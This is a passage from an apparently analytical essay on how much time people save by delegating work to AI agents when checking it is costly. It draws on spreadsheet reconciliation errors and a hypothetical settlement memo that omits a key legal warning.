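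To reconcile accounts, an accountant matches a company's ledger to its bank statements. If the only way to check the matches is to redo them all, checking takes as long as doing the work (v = H), and no agent saves time, however good it is. The accountant can then save time only by checking less or by making the work easier to check.

Some quick checks are quite effective. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) recommends asking whether all the expected records are present, whether signs and dates make sense, and whether totals agree with an independent source. In the spreadsheet tests by Poeltl and colleagues, one agent modelled 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46, and another recorded a payroll-tax payment as money coming in. Counting the payments would expose the first error and checking the signs would expose the second. Neither check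 would catch a misread instruction that affects every figure consistently.

Suppose these checks take one hour instead of four and miss 30% of bad reconciliations, and each miss loses the accountant 40 hours. According to the earlier table, the accountant gains 1.5 hours per task with an agent that is right 90% of the time and loses 2.2 with one that is right 65% of the time. The best agent solved 59% of Poeltl and colleagues' harder tasks, so the accountant should do the full check on work that difficult or not delegate it. It would help if the agent listed each match with its two records and put the unmatched items first, so the accountant could spend the hour where errors are most likely.

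The Millbrook settlement is the hardest case. Suppose the agent's memo recommends accepting the town's offer but doesn't warn the clients about the words "with prejudice". Every citation is correct, so a lawyer who checks them all finds nothing wrong. The clients sign in January 2026 and get their three-year permits. When the permits run out in 2029, the clients discover they can no longer use their best argument against the ordinance.

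Williams slightly overstates the case in arguing that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. A lawyer who settles such disputes every month would look for those words without redoing anything, and the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught few of either. The firm also can't learn its miss rate from complaints, because by 2029 it may have sent out hundreds of memos with the same gap.

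Before opening the agent's memo, the lawyer can reduce the risk by reading the town's offer and listing the issues the advice must cover. This takes some of the time that delegation was supposed to save, and it helps only if the lawyer knows the field.
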